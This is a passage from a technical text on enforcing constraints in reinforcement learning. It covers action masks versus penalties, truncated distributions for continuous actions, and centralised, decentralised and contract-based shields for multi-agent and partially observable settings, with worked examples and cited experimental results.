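The action "go" at an occupied crossing may keep a false starting value of 20, as it can under correction. If the programmer forgets the mask, the algorithm uses that value and rates a step leading to the occupied crossing at 0.95 × 20 = 19. With the mask, it uses the value of waiting, 9.5, and gets 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9.

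### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

The experiments that researchers still cite most often for masking are Huang and Ontañón's, which are small by today's standards. An agent played µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and earned one point each time a worker harvested a resource and one each time it brought a resource back. Each game lasted at most 200 steps, and training lasted 500,000 steps. Each command had eight parts, including which unit should act. A random choice of unit was valid one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map and about one time in 300 on a 24 × 24 map.

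The mask covered only two of the eight parts of an action, the acting unit and the target of an attack, so the agent could still give invalid commands. The alternative to masking was a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives the mean return at the end of training over four runs.

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training | Naive masking |
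|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the result depended on the size of the penalty. Agents scored the full 40 points with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 1. On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to stop choosing invalid units but never learned to harvest. They took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps to get their first reward, compared with 250 to 400 for the masked agents, and by then they had probably learned from the penalties that doing little was safest.

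Naive masking did surprisingly well. On the smallest map, the agent even learned to cross to the other side and harvest there. But its policy changed far more between updates than with correct masking, and on the largest map it took 49 percent of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18 percent.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents kept 43 to 84 percent of their return and gave 64 to 165 commands per game to units that could not carry them out. Such a command mostly wastes a step in µRTS, but a warehouse robot would carry out the forbidden action.

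### Why agents learn slowly without a mask

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training without a mask goes so badly, which the proof that a mask yields a correct gradient does not. It traces the problem to the network's shared weights. In its example, an agent is in a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, the score also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it.

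They prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. If the agent has n actions, all equally likely at first, then after T updates the probability of the suppressed action at the unvisited state is at most

e^(−K_T) / n

K_T is the sum of how much each update lowered the score, weighted by how similar the visited states are to the unvisited one. With 43 actions and K_T = 5, the agent would choose "descend" at the staircase fewer than twice in 10,000 visits. A bonus for randomness sets a lower bound on this probability but makes learning less efficient.

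In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the measured probability of "descend" at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames when agents trained without a mask, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1. The best network trained without a mask still finished with a return of 43.9, close to the 45.6 that the same network reached with a mask. The agents mostly recovered given enough training, so the near-total failure of penalties in µRTS is probably partly due to its short training runs.

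The theorem assumes that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one. This holds for actions that achieve nothing, such as descending where there are no stairs, but it need not hold for actions that violate a constraint. A robot may well gain by driving into an occupied crossing, in which case its score for the "go" action would rise without a mask or a penalty.

When Zabounidis and colleagues repeated the test of removing the mask, the Craftax agent's return dropped from 45.6 to −0.9, a much worse result than in µRTS. The games may account for part of the difference, since an idle harvester only loses time, while a Craftax player has to act to stay alive. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's internal features, which were almost the same in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not (a correlation of 0.8 or more), because training with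 the mask had not required the network to tell them apart.

Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as well. An extra output for each action estimates whether it is valid, and training gives more weight to mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour. After training, the predictions replace the true mask. The return was 43.2 with the predicted mask. With the true mask it was 48.8, which was higher than for an agent trained without the extra task. The predictions were about 99 percent accurate, which is good enough for a game but not for a strict constraint, because each wrong prediction can allow a forbidden action or block the only useful one.

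A robot whose rule depends only on its own observations can normally keep the true mask, unless the mask takes too long to compute. Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where each action refines the design and checking it may take extensive simulation. Engineers then usually use penalties instead. Reboul and colleagues consider penalties a poor way to learn a mask, because a penalty mixes a fixed fact (this action is forbidden) with the random variation in the reward.

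They study a case in which a linear formula with d unknown coefficients determines what is permitted, and each attempt reveals the formula's exact value for that action. The agent still has to make forbidden attempts to learn the rule, but a sensible algorithm makes at most d of them, however many states and actions there are. It can also choose where to make them. In their model a forbidden attempt ends the episode, so testing a doubtful action at the end of a rewarding route loses less reward than testing it at the start, if both tests reveal the same thing.

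### Continuous actions

When the action is a speed, the sum in the formula becomes an integral over the permitted region:

π′(a | o) = π(a | o) / Z(o), where Z(o) is the probability that the policy's draw lands in C(o)

This is called a truncated distribution. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2, and the limit near an occupied crossing is 0.4. About 6.7 percent of draws are permitted, so Z is 0.067. Projection would set the other 93 percent to 0.4, whereas under the truncated distribution the robot draws speeds from the whole permitted range, with an average of about 0.31.

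The simplest way to sample only permitted speeds is to draw from the original policy until a permitted speed appears. This requires only a test of whether a given speed is permitted, so the permitted region can have any shape. In the example, it takes about 15 draws on average. If the policy's mean rises to 1.0, it takes about 740, and an untrained network can easily produce a mean that far off.

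Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, combine rejection with a penalty to reduce the number of draws. The training software records each rejected draw as if the robot had stood still for a step and received a penalty. The robot never executes the forbidden actions, and the policy learns to propose fewer of them. Hung and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original problem is also a best policy for this altered one. They also train the policy for all weightings of reward and penalty at once, so they don't have to search for a good weighting.

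On eight robot-control and resource-allocation tasks, between 72 and nearly 100 percent of the trained network's raw samples were permitted actions. The method usually needed between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer of the computationally heavy optimisations that projection requires. It still needed some because the tests kept projection as a fallback, so the guarantee of compliance ultimately came from correction.

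Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, instead limit the search to 100 rejections. Their software then switches to a random walk inside the permitted region, which is slower but finishes in predictable time. With a mean speed of 0.7, the switch would happen in about one in a thousand decisions, and with a mean of 1.0, in 87 percent of them. The walk requires a convex region or several separate convex pieces. For other shapes, they suggest using a fallback action, which shifts the distribution towards that action.

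#### Rescaling instead of rejecting

An earlier paper from the same group avoids the search altogether. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe three masks for convex regions. The ray mask shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre c of the permitted region:

new action = c + (distance from c to the edge of the permitted region / distance from c to the edge of the full range) × (a − c)

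Both distances are measured from c in the direction of the drawn action a. If speeds range from 0 to 1 and the permitted ones from 0 to 0.4, then c is 0.2. A draw of 0.7 becomes 0.2 + (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.325, and a draw of 1.0 becomes 0.4. Different draws always produce different speeds, so there is no action aliasing. But the mask also changes draws that were already permitted, such as 0.4, which becomes 0.25.

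The generator mask represents the region with a centre and a set of line segments, and the network outputs how far to move along each segment. It works like the learned map of Theile and colleagues, but uses a formula instead of a trained generator. The distributional mask is the truncated distribution, which the software samples using only the random walk.

Stolz and colleagues trained agents with PPO, running each method ten times on each task. The table shows mean returns after training, where higher is better.

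| Method | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | Quadrotor in 2D | Quadrotor in 3D | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random permitted replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

The masks did much better than random replacement on the first and last tasks and about as well with the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues suspect that masks help most when the permitted region is fairly large, since that region covered 70 percent of the range in the first task and little more than a quarter with the quadrotors. The walking robot does not fit this pattern, because only about 8 percent of its range was permitted. Its total power was limited, and an episode ended at the first breach, which explains the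 score of 1 without enforcement. Without any power limit, plain PPO did slightly better than the ray mask.

The distributional mask was not used in the walking task because it made training about 170 times slower. The ray mask multiplied computing time by 2.7 and the generator mask by 1.6.

#### The missing term in continuous updates

The 2024 version of the distributional mask treated Z as a constant in the update, which is naive masking again. The correct derivative has two terms:

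derivative of log π′ = derivative of log π − derivative of log Z

In the speed example, the policy is a normal distribution, so the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (a − mean) / variance. A draw of 0.35 gives −8.75, and a draw of 0.25 gives −11.25. Both are large and negative because every permitted speed lies far below the policy's mean of 0.7. Subtracting the second term, the derivative of log Z, which is −9.69, leaves 0.94 for the faster draw and −1.56 for the slower one. The result is now positive for draws above the average permitted speed and negative for draws below it. Without the second term, a small error in the estimated advantages can push the mean a long way in either direction.

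Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff tested how much this matters on three tasks, using PPO and soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards randomness. When each action dimension had its own upper and lower limit, they calculated Z exactly. For other convex regions, they approximated it with a box that fits inside the region or encloses it. Agents trained without Z mostly failed to learn, while those trained with exact or approximate values usually succeeded. The one clear exception was the quadrotor with PPO and a non-box region, where training without Z worked slightly better than using the approximations.

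The enclosing box often led to the highest returns, although it was usually the least accurate approximation. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff attribute this to very small values of Z, which make the calculation unstable, so overestimating Z does less harm than underestimating it. A robot with a single speed limit doesn't need an approximation, because the exact formula takes almost no extra time.

### Masking each step or conditioning on the whole route

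Masking makes every step comply, so the whole route complies. But it does not give routes the same probabilities as running the original policy many times and keeping only the compliant runs.

Suppose a robot first chooses x with probability 0.9 or y with probability 0.1, and both are permitted. Only 1 percent of the policy's next choices are permitted after x, while all of them are permitted after y.

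| | Starts with x | Starts with y |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy takes this action and then complies | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Masking each step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Keeping only compliant runs | 0.009 / 0.109 = 0.083 | 0.1 / 0.109 = 0.917 |

The masked robot starts with x in 90 percent of runs and then has to take an action that its policy rarely chooses. Only 8 percent of the runs that comply without masking start with x. The two figures differ because masking divides the probability of each permitted action by the total probability of the permitted actions at that step. This multiplies the probability of the compliant route through x by 100 and leaves that of the route through y unchanged, whereas conditioning on compliance multiplies both by 9.2.

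Choosing actions step by step would reproduce the conditional probabilities only if each action were weighted by the chance that the original policy complies from then on. The backward computation that removes dead ends only checks whether the robot can still comply. It can after x, so x remains permitted, however unlikely the policy is to comply from there.

Keeping only compliant runs is possible in a simulator, but it quickly requires too much computation. If the policy picks a permitted action 40 percent of the time, as at the occupied crossing, only about one run in 91 million complies at all 20 of 20 such steps. When the environment is random, conditioning on compliance also favours runs with lucky circumstances. The crossing would be free more often in the compliant runs than in all runs, and a robot cannot make that happen through its choice of actions.

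The same distortion affects language models that have to write in a fixed format. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software can mask every token that would break the format's grammar. Suppose a form accepts only the answers "approve" and "reject". The model starts with "approve" 90 percent of the time, but in 99 percent of those cases it would continue with "only if" and a condition. The mask blocks that continuation, so the answer is "approve" nine times in ten. Without the mask, 92 percent of the answers that fit the form would be "reject". Masking keeps the output grammatical, but the probabilities no longer reflect what the model would have written. One remedy is to estimate, from earlier attempts, how likely each token is to lead to a grammatical ending and weight the tokens accordingly, which requires generating more text.

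For a robot that keeps learning under its mask, the distortion is mostly temporary. If starting with x lowers the return, the policy shifts towards y. The problem is more serious when an engineer adds a mask to a finished policy, for example one that copies human drivers. The drivers may have chosen x only because they meant to do what the mask now forbids.

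## Rules that depend on what other agents do

So far, each robot has had its own set of permitted actions, which an engineer could write without knowing what the other robot would choose. A rule against collisions is different, because a collision depends on both robots' actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Every combination is safe except (1, 1), and the team gets the highest reward from (1, 0).

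The safe joint actions are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). To allow all three, each agent's set of permitted actions would have to contain both 0 and 1. But agents that choose separately could then also produce (1, 1), which is unsafe. So no pair of separate sets allows exactly the safe joint actions.

An engineer might permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Each agent then keeps only 0, and the team loses its best combination. The engineer might instead permit every action that appears in some safe combination. Both agents then keep 0 and 1 and can reach the unsafe combination (1, 1), as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) show with a nearly identical example in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*.

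At a free crossing, "go" corresponds to 1, while "wait" and "turn" both correspond to 0. Of the nine joint actions, only the one in which both robots choose "go" is unsafe. If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, each can only wait or turn, and neither ever crosses.

Correcting each robot's action separately can even cause a collision. Suppose both robots approach the crossing through narrow lanes like the one described earlier. In such a lane, a robot that has just arrived at a free crossing must go, because waiting could trap it. The robots arrive at the same step, and both policies output "wait". Each robot's safeguard replaces "wait" with "go", the only permitted action, and the robots collide. The model used to determine the permitted actions did not include collisions between two robots that enter together.

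### Checking the joint action centrally

A central checker that receives both proposals before either robot moves can prevent this collision. Researchers have long restricted joint actions, though not always for safety. *Coordination Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Lau, Lee and Hsu, 2012) used hard constraints on joint actions to speed up learning under a central controller. In its football example, three players have 5, 4 and 2 actions, which makes 40 joint actions. Forbidding a pass to a teammate who is moving next to an opponent removes 6 of them, and forbidding passes to the third player removes another 8. The controller also learns which constraints to switch on in each state, because a risky pass may be worth trying near the goal.

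*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) treats the whole team as one player and builds a central shield with the same backward computation used for a single agent. If the proposed joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action it changes receives a penalty.

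Changing the fewest actions does not always cause the least disruption. Suppose a blue agent in a corridor is about to move right, and an orange agent in the cell to its right is about to move left. Stopping both is safe but changes two actions, while stopping only one is unsafe because the other would run into it. The shield can prevent the collision with a single change only by making one agent reverse.

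On four grid maps with two agents, the central shield prevented every collision during learning. With more than two agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute the shield on these maps, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions and joint positions.

The central shield also needs communication at every step, since each robot must send its proposal and wait for the answer. Some rules require this communication unless the agents agree on their actions in advance. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action, where no agent can tell from its own choice whether the team complies.

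### Shields for regions and shields that follow the agents

To reduce the computation, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divide the map into regions, such as three-by-three blocks of cells, and give each region its own shield. They call this factored shielding. It differs from a factorised shield, which has one mask per agent and no communication at run time.

An agent at a border must request to cross into the next region, and it stays where it is unless both regions' shields allow the move. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of a corridor and a second covers cells 4 to 6. The blue agent is in cell 3, and the orange agent wants to move there from cell 4. The second shield lets it leave, but the first blocks its entry, so the orange agent stays in cell 4. The second shield must allow for this by keeping other agents out of cell 4 until the orange agent has left.

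In two navigation tasks with four agents, the regional shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. But negotiating at borders takes some time. On one grid map, agents needed 14 steps to reach their targets with regional shields and 12 with a central one. Brorholt and colleagues object that dividing the map saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact.

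Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed regions with shields that move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, and it splits again when they move apart. The agents waste fewer steps at borders, but if they all gather in one place, the software must compute a central shield on the spot.

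The short lookahead weakens the guarantee. Suppose a robot needs three steps to stop and the shield looks only two steps ahead. The shield may let the robot speed up towards an obstacle because no collision is possible within two steps. By the time the shield recomputes, it may be too late to prevent a crash. Xiao and colleagues' proof of safety at every step seems to assume that each new shield starts in a state from which the agents can still stay safe. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the method does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

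In simulations with up to 12 agents and known dynamics, the moving shields prevented all collisions. When a neural network had to learn the dynamics first, safety rates stayed above 90 percent with eight agents. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a guarantee "with high probability", but they do not analyse how the network's errors add up from step to step.

### Giving one agent right of way

Robots that cannot communicate need separate permitted sets whose every combination is safe. Melcer and colleagues derive such sets in advance from a central shield. For each situation, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and then tries to add further actions, one agent at a time. It keeps an addition only if all the new combinations are safe. At the free crossing, it could proceed as follows:

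1. Start with wait for both robots.
2. Add go for robot 1, because (go, wait) is safe.
3. Add turn for robot 1, because (turn, wait) is safe.
4. Reject go for robot 2, because it would make (go, go) possible.
5. Add turn for robot 2, because it is safe with all three of robot 1's actions.

Robot 1 may now do anything, while robot 2 may only wait or turn, so robot 1 has right of way. The two sets allow six of the eight safe joint actions. If the algorithm had started with robot 2's additions, robot 2 would have right of way instead.

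The order can affect the reward as well. In the example with 0 and 1, the best combination, (1, 0), remains allowed only if agent 1's actions are added first. The algorithm checks only safety, which gives no basis for choosing between the orders. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, instead choose the sets that allow the largest number of safe joint actions. That criterion doesn't distinguish between the orders in this example either, because both allow two combinations.

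The more robots there are, the more safe behaviour the separate sets exclude. If ten robots surround the crossing and each can go or wait, 11 joint actions are safe, one where they all wait and ten where exactly one robot goes. Separate sets can allow at most two of these, because only one robot can have "go" in its set. The robots can still take turns, provided they all know whose turn it is.

Melcer and colleagues prove that their separate masks enforce the same safety rule as the central shield. In the worst case, the masks leave each agent only one allowed action. The proof requires that each agent can work out which mask applies. In their experiments, agents with separate masks earned about as much reward as agents under a central shield.

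The algorithm needs a central shield as input, and computing that shield requires a model and a safety rule. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis address teams for which neither is available, but they assume every agent sees the full state.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent instead of a central one, using a small model that contains only what that agent observes. Such a model normally has to allow for anything the other agents might do, which can leave the agent without a safe action. To prevent this, the method uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent relies on guarantees about what the others will do.

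Their main example is a line of ten cars, in which each of the nine controlled cars must keep a distance of between 0 and 200 metres from the car in front. A shield that looks only at the car in front does not exist for most of these cars. If the car behind hits a car, that car stops dead and can no longer control the distance ahead. But if the car behind promises never to hit it, a shield becomes possible. The last car has nobody behind it, so it can keep its promise without relying on anyone, and the reasoning works forward from there:

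- shield 1 keeps promise 1 and assumes nothing
- shield 2 keeps promise 2 and assumes promise 1
- shield 3 keeps promise 3 and assumes promises 1 and 2

The remaining cars follow the same pattern. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the whole team is safe if the promises together imply the safety rule and each local shield always leaves its agent at least one action. Engineers use the promises only when computing the shields, so the cars do not have to communicate on the road.

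The fixed order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose both robots at the crossing promise that there will be no collision, and each relies on the other's promise. Robot 1's model then contains no collisions, so "go" looks safe. The same holds for robot 2, and both drive in. With a fixed order, one robot must make a promise it can keep alone, such as never going while the other is at the crossing, and the other robot can then go.

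Separate shields take much less time to compute than a central one. For a line of three cars with a maximum distance of only 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. In the ten-car line, the nine controlled cars all have the same task, so one local shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, was enough for all of them.

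Engineers still have to write the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", and each promise can depend only on promises earlier in the order. Suppose two robots carry a long shelf, and each promises to keep its end level. Neither can keep this promise unless the other does, so neither promise can come first. An engineer may find a version that works, such as having robot 1 promise never to release its grip, but the method does not help with finding it.

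### Contracts that the software checks as a whole

Adalat and colleagues remove the fixed order by checking all the promises together. They call each agent's promise a local obligation. A contract is a set of these obligations, one for each agent. In Pressure Plate, one of their test tasks, a runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Two other agents hold the doors open, one each, and a door is open only while its holder stands on a pressure plate.

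The global rule is that the runner must always have a way back. If Z means that the team has reached the goal, I_k that the runner is in door k, A_k that it is past door k, and B_k that it can still return to the near side, the rule for each door is

G((¬Z ∧ (I_k ∨ A_k)) → B_k)

If a holder steps off its plate after the runner has passed, the door closes and the team breaks the rule, whatever the runner does. A runner that must be safe however the holders behave therefore cannot go through either door, so it can never reach the goal.

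The contract method makes the crossing possible in five steps.

1. **Write the obligations.** Each holder must not abandon its plate before the team reaches the goal. The runner's obligation is the global rule itself. The software checks that the obligations together imply the global rule, which is immediate here.
2. **Build an automaton for each obligation.** Each works like the automaton for the lane rule. A holder's automaton enters its "broken" state when the holder abandons its plate.
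3. **Combine the automata with the model.** A combined state x contains the positions of all the agents, the states of the doors and the state of each automaton.
4. **Delete states that could lead to a breach.** A state survives only if the software can find a non-empty set of actions for each agent such that every combination leads to a surviving state.
5. **Give each agent its own set as a mask.** If several choices of sets are safe, the software picks the one with the largest total number of permitted actions.

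In symbols, the fourth step repeats the following computation until nothing changes:

W_(k+1) = the states x in W_k with no broken obligation such that, for some non-empty action sets R_1, …, R_n, every joint action in R_1 × … × R_n surely leads to a state in W_k

The contract is certified if its obligations imply the global rule and the starting state survives. The sets may contain just one action each, so a state survives whenever a central shield could meet all the obligations from that state onward. Splitting the shield among the agents therefore eliminates no additional states at this stage, but the masks may later exclude useful combinations of actions.

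The holders' obligations matter mainly in the fifth step. Suppose a holder is on its plate and the runner is in front of the open door. Each can stay put or make one of four moves, and any move would take the holder off its plate. It is unsafe for the holder to leave while the runner enters, so the software can allow either action but not both.

| | Holder's actions | Runner's actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
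| The holder may leave, the runner may not enter | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| The holder must stay, the runner may enter | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Without the holder's obligation, the software would choose the first row, and the runner would never get through the door. The obligation makes leaving the plate a breach, so the software must choose the second row. Similarly, in the example with 0 and 1, if agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1 can be allowed both actions and the team can play (1, 0).

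The obligation doesn't require a holder to go to its plate in the first place. In the experiments, the holders learned to go there from a reward for approaching their plates.

Adalat and colleagues prove that if a contract is certified and every agent always acts within its mask, the team never breaks the global rule. The proof uses the same induction as for a single agent. Every combination of actions that the masks allow keeps the team in the surviving set W, where all obligations hold, and together the obligations imply the rule. The agents can safely rely on each other's promises, unlike the robots at the crossing that each promised no collision, because the software has already checked every combination of permitted actions.

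This check covers the joint states of the whole team, so it has the same scaling problem as a central shield. The main experiments involved only two or three learning agents.

### Choosing a contract during training

Several certified contracts can guarantee the same rule but lead to different rewards. At the crossing, one contract might give right of way to robot 1 and another to robot 2. Agents can also earn more reward under a stricter contract than under a looser one, because having fewer options may make it easier for them to learn to coordinate.

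Before training, the software tries many combinations of simple obligations and stores the certified contracts in a library. During training, a bandit algorithm, which balances trying options against using the best one found so far, selects a contract for each block of episodes. Each contract's score is

average recent return + β √(log(1 + N_total) / N)

N is the number of blocks in which the team used this contract, and N_total is the sum of N over all contracts. Each block's weight in both the counts and the averages shrinks by 5 percent with every later block, because the agents keep learning and old results become misleading. The constant β determines how strongly the algorithm favours contracts with little recent data.

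Suppose β is 1, contract A has averaged 8 over the last 13 blocks, and contract B earned 7.5 in a single block just before them. A's weighted count is 9.7 and B's is 0.5, so A scores 8.5 and B scores 9.7. The algorithm tries B again, even though B's average is lower.

Agents can change contracts safely because every contract in the library is certified and changes happen only between episodes, but they must all switch together. If robot 1 follows the contract that gives it right of way while robot 2 follows the opposite one, both may go. The agents therefore need to communicate occasionally during training, but not while acting.

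Adalat and colleagues also show that the library preserves the best safe return if some certified contract permits every action that a best safe policy takes in the states it reaches. That policy is then available to the team, and no policy under a certified contract can do better because all such policies are safe. The theorem does not guarantee that the team will find this contract or learn this policy. The bandit algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and training cannot compensate for a library that lacks a suitable contract.

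### Tests in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The last column of the table shows whether masks can enforce the chosen rule when each mask must be safe whatever the other agents do.

| Environment | Rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Masks safe against any teammate |
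|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | keep a safe distance | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | never try to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Flatland | trains must not block each other | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Connector | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| RWARE (warehouse) | make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure Plate | keep the runner's way back open | 2 | 1 | no |

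In the three environments where ordinary factorised shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward. Their results approached those of a shielded learner with one central policy for the whole team, which served as an upper benchmark. Contracts added little or no training time, excluding the time to build the library.

In the other three environments, the rule depends on something a single agent cannot control. In Connector, for instance, an agent cannot force a teammate off its reserved route. Adalat and colleagues conclude that no factorised shield exists for these rules, but this holds only if every mask must be safe whatever the teammates do. The right-of-way method needs only one safe joint action in each situation, so it could probably have produced masks here too, as long as each agent could tell which mask applied. It was not among the 15 variants, so the experiments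 don't show how much contracts improve on it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the bandit algorithm. In Pressure Plate, only one contract was certified, so the algorithm had no choice to make. In Level-Based Foraging, Adalat and colleagues set β to zero because some safe contracts earned little reward and trying them repeatedly would have slowed learning.

### When a teammate breaks its promise

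The safety theorem for contracts no longer applies once an agent acts outside its mask. Suppose a holder in Pressure Plate has a motor fault and rolls off its plate after the runner has passed the door. The door closes and the team breaks the global rule, even though the runner always obeyed its mask. The masks are also undefined from then on, because the software computed them only for states where all obligations hold. An engineer who expects such faults has to add a default action for the runner.

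Masks that are safe whatever teammates do don't have this weakness. If agent 1 may choose only 0, a faulty agent 2 can choose 1 without causing harm. Under the contract that allows (1, 0), the same fault can lead to (1, 1). The team gains reward by relying on its members, but a fault in any of them can then cause harm.

When promises are in a fixed order and each relies only on earlier ones, a broken promise affects only some of the guarantees. If agent 3 breaks its promise, agents 1 and 2 can still keep theirs, but later agents may lose their protection. An engineer can therefore put the most reliable agents first, if the task allows it. A contract checked as a whole has no such order, so any breach may undermine every other obligation.

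Even rare faults add up in a large team. If each of ten robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an action outside its mask at any step, independently of the others, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does so within 100 steps. The theorem doesn't cover any of these breaches, though most of them may be harmless.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) likewise assumes that all agents follow the protocol their software computes, and contrasts this with methods that predict how people will behave. Under this assumption, warehouse robots can rely on each other but not on a human worker, so each robot must be able to stop for the worker without help from its teammates.

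## Rules that depend on what an agent cannot see

Masks work only if each robot can tell which mask applies. The permitted set C(o) depends on what the robot observes, but whether an action is dangerous depends on the actual state, and several states can produce the same observation.

Suppose the backward computation has found, for every state s, the set Safe(s) of actions that keep future compliance possible. A robot that acts only on its latest observation can then rely on

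C(o) = all actions that are in Safe(s) for every state s in which the robot might observe o

On the open floor, this overlap causes little trouble. If a pallet hides the crossing, the robot may still wait or turn away, because both are safe whether the crossing is free or occupied. In the narrow lane, where the robot cannot turn, the same pallet leaves it with no permitted action. We still assume that the crossing is never occupied at two successive steps.

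| What the pallet hides | Safe action |
|---|---|
| The robot has just entered the lane, and the crossing is free | go |
| The robot has just entered the lane, and the crossing is occupied | wait |
| The robot has waited at an occupied crossing, which is now free | go |

There is a safe action in each situation, but no action is safe in all three.

### Keeping track of the possible states

Memory removes some of this ambiguity. A robot that saw the crossing occupied one step ago and waited knows that the crossing is free now, even if someone has since put a pallet in the way. Software can draw such conclusions by keeping a set B, called the belief support, of all states that fit the robot's history. After an action a and a new observation o′, the set becomes

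B′ = all states s′ that a could reach from some state in B and in which the robot might observe o′

Memory doesn't help a robot that has just entered the lane. The crossing was free when it entered, but another robot may have driven into the crossing since. B therefore contains both possibilities, and no action is safe in both.

The robot has to avoid this situation in advance, so the backward computation must run on sets of states instead of single states. It deletes a set if no action leads to a surviving set under every possible observation. In the example, it deletes the set for a robot that has just entered the lane and cannot see the crossing. The robot may then enter the lane only when no pallet can block its view. Intersecting the sets Safe(s) at each step would miss this restriction, because Safe(s) assumes that the robot will be able to see the state later.

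In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combine this kind of shield with deep reinforcement learning. They use an earlier theorem that an agent's ability to avoid bad states with certainty depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each is. The worst-case models described above are therefore sufficient if the rule only forbids bad states and doesn't also require the agent to reach a goal.

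Even the smallest of their six test tasks has 37 states and so about 137 billion possible sets. Their software avoids listing them all by using a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smallest task and 167 seconds for the largest, which has 5,976 states.

Agents trained for 5,000 episodes on each task with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. Averaged over the tasks, agents without a shield committed 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, with at most one per episode, while shielded agents committed none. Giving an agent the extra input B without restricting its actions sped up learning on some tasks but did not make it safe. For example, in one maze, an unshielded agent that was unsure of its position rated moving south at 784 and moving west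 at 733. It moved south, although this was dangerous from some of its possible positions, and hit an obstacle.

The shield can also give an agent good reason to gather information. In a task where the agent must evade a faster robot, the shield at one point blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned the whole grid, which shrank B. But requiring certainty can keep an agent from reaching its goal. A shielded rover with uncertain movements had to turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. In very short episodes, it never reached its goal, while an unshielded rover took the risk and often succeeded.

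Larger environments need a different way of computing the shield. In 2025, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning* divided the task into subproblems and built the shield from them. This method kept agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle.

### What a single supervisor must be able to tell apart

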